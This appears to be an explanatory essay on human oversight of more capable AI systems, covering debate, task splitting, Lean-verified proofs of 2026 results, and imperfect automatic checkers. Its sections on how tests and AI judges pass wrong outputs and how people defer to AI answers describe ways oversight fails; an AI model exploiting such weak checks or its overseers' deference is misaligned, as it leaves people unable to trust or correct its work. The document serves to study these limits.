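Earlier experiments suggest that debate works best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. As Carro and colleagues recount, a 2022 experiment found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate without such private information did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

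Debate can also fail when a false claim rests on so many plausible steps that even the opponent can't find the wrong one. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument and have designed more elaborate forms of debate to deal with it. Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap. But success fell in all four games as the system got stronger.

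### Splitting a task into parts people can check

Suppose a company reports that its emissions fell by 20 percent in five years, and an AI system concludes from thousands of documents that this is true. A person can check the conclusion in stages:

1. The AI divides the question into smaller ones, such as the emissions in the first year, the emissions in the last year, and whether both figures cover the same factories.
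2. It answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the others to the person, who can also correct its answers.
3. If a part is still too hard to check, the AI divides it again, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends.
4. The AI combines the answers, and the person reviews the result.

How the question is divided determines what anyone looks at. If no part covers whether the company sold its dirtiest factory, every answer can be right and the conclusion still misleading.

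*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that splitting helped people with some of the questions on which an AI model was least sure. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that need a web search, 25 points on questions about long passages and 18 points on very hard academic questions, though each gain rests on about 30 questions or fewer. Splitting did not help people tell whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. The researchers think this is because the model divided up the conversation's subject matter, when the person needed to judge the speaker's honesty.

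*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that help of this kind can make people worse at the one task they were there to do. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and took the most common answer among three people. Without help, these groups of three were right 62.5 percent of the time and an AI model 65.3 percent. Because the groups and the model made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78 percent of the time.

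| | No help | AI's three best answers | Task split by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right when the AI alone was wrong | about 36% | 21% | 22% |
| Unsafe plans recognised | 90% | 81% | 85% |

Splitting raised overall accuracy a little because people adopted more of the AI's right answers. But they also adopted more of its wrong ones, which the human judge is there to correct. The three answers appeared in random order with no sign of the model's confidence, so position bias can't explain why people so often chose the model's top answer when it was wrong.

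The splitting was also less thorough than it sounds. On one set of questions about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96 percent of the parts, and in most sessions it left none blank, so people were mostly approving its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the decline, and on some questions the AI assistant lacked the web search that the AI working alone could use. A fairer test of splitting would leave the doubtful parts blank and hide the AI's answers to them.

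People also need to know which parts to check first. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, planted faults in different steps of more than 100 automated workflows. Faults in the last step did the most damage, since no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, because a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Steps that combined many earlier results were also risky. AI models did the checking in that study, but a person with limited time could reasonably start in the same places.

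### What a proof checker does

Splitting works best in mathematics, where it can continue until no step needs judgment. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small part of the software, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

One example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and the proof has to contain a whole number whose double is their sum. That number is a + b, and the kernel confirms that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b. If the proof had used a × b instead, the kernel would have rejected it.

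Lean's kernel checks the proof the same way whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. People must still trust the kernel and the axioms, and read the definitions and the theorem. If someone defined an even number as a multiple of 1, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. Software has the same problem. If the only requirement for a program that sorts names is that its output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The requirement must also say that every name is kept.

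### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The ordinary written version, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is well over 100 pages long, and a specialist might spend months on it. Scientific American could still report almost at once that the Lean check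 "all but guarantees its correctness". Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing Lean proofs was extremely tedious until very recently, but that several other recent AI results in mathematics have also come with one.

The official problem comes in four versions, and a proof of any one of them would settle it. OpenAI's system proved the two in which the smooth flow breaks down. The official wording is public and precise, so mathematicians can compare the theorem in Lean with it, which is far less work than reading the proof.

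OpenAI's next result was harder to judge. In October, the company announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). OpenAI gave this and two other discoveries to teams of outside experts. Their duties included verifying the proofs, explaining them in terms people could follow and checking the credit given to earlier work, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026).

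In early November, a committee of five physicists and mathematicians was checking that the definitions in the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof matched the standard ones and that the Lean proof matched the written one. Later that month, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether the formal proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced.

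At first, the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the object in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests. Lean would have accepted the proof despite both problems.

Human judges succeeded here as well as Lean, though few people could have done the job. One committee member, Michael Douglas, had already worked on a related project. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues used Lean to construct a much simpler quantum field theory and prove that it satisfied a recognised set of axioms (*Formalization of QFT*, 2026). A judge without that kind of background could run the checker on the Yang–Mills proof and still not notice that the theorem was too weak.

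### A correct result that nobody understands

A proof can be correct and precisely stated without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating it as a benchmark. They fear that producing true statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

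Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that interpreting an AI system's proof may take a "village of mathematicians", as interpreting a human proof sometimes does.

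The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) considers both correctness and understanding necessary. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The institute called this a moment of enormous historic significance, but expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Its prize rules still require the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

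How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula is right can rely on the checked theorem, but a mathematician who hopes to use the method on another problem has to understand why it works. Nguyen seems right that no single person has to understand everything, but a community still needs time to read, and AI systems can now produce long proofs faster than people can study them.

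### When the automatic checker can be wrong

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Programmers usually rely on tests, which try a program on some examples, and companies often have one AI model judge another's answers. These checkers sometimes pass wrong outputs, which limits how much a system can gain by trying again.

With a perfect checker, an AI system could keep trying until something passes, and the result would be right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when the checker is imperfect. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 5 percent of attempts, and 95 percent of correct programs and 5 percent of wrong ones pass the tests. On each attempt, the chance of getting a correct program that passes is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75 percent. The chance of getting a wrong program that passes is 0.95 × 0.05, also 4.75 percent,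 so a program that passes is as likely to be wrong as right.

If the system submits the first program that passes, ten attempts give it a 32 percent chance of submitting a correct program and the same chance of submitting a wrong one. With thirty attempts, each chance is about 47 percent. More attempts can't raise the share of correct programs among those that pass, just as a longer list of search results doesn't make the accepted result more trustworthy. With better tests that passed only 0.5 percent of wrong programs, about 91 percent of the programs that passed would be correct.

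Extra attempts can even do harm when some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the model solves easy tasks in half its attempts and hard ones in 1 percent. With the original tests, after five attempts it will have submitted a program for 97 percent of the easy tasks. From then on, nearly all the new submissions are for hard tasks, where about five wrong programs pass for every correct one. Continuing is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct program is at least five times the harm of a wrong one.

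Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a large gap of this kind in published data from an older model, Llama-3-8B. Over many attempts at a set of mathematics problems, the model produced at least one right answer to 98 percent of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43 percent.

Adding more AI judges may not solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight AI judges, so a majority vote would accept them. Iyengar also found, on three sets of programming problems, that wrong programs from more capable models passed the checks more often, perhaps because their faults are subtler. Tests that were good enough for one model may therefore need tightening for a more capable one.

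A model may detect an error and still not act on it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers to logic and science problems. On the logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still used it 93 to 100 percent of the time when given it during the task. Similarly, some of the doctors who listened to heart sounds gave up a correct classification for the AI's wrong one. It is therefore safer to have ordinary software block an output that fails a check than to tell the model about the failure and hope that it responds.

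### Does assistance keep people in charge?

Carro and colleagues see debate as a viable way for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlapped less with an AI model's than a second model's did. This is another reason to keep people involved, since a person can catch errors that another model may miss.

The opposing view is that the person now trusts the critic, the debaters or the software that divided the task, and can't check those either. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* describes a conflict between full savings and full oversight, which an assistant doesn't remove if its users accept whatever it tells them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that people are hard to help when they already have output from a system they know is usually right.

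Moving trust from one machine to another can still be a great improvement. A mathematician who relies on Lean's kernel instead of 10,000 agents is trusting a small program that others can examine and rerun. But a manager who has a second language model approve the first one's work may gain very little, because both models can have the same unmeasured blind spot.

Planting errors in the assistant's output can show whether a person is still in charge. If the person's verdict still follows the assistant every time, the assistant is making the decision. The members of the Yang–Mills committee decided for themselves what the proof had to show and wrote their own tests for it. This gave them much more control than the people who worked on Shi and colleagues' split-up questions about cultures, who mostly reviewed answers that a model had already filled in.
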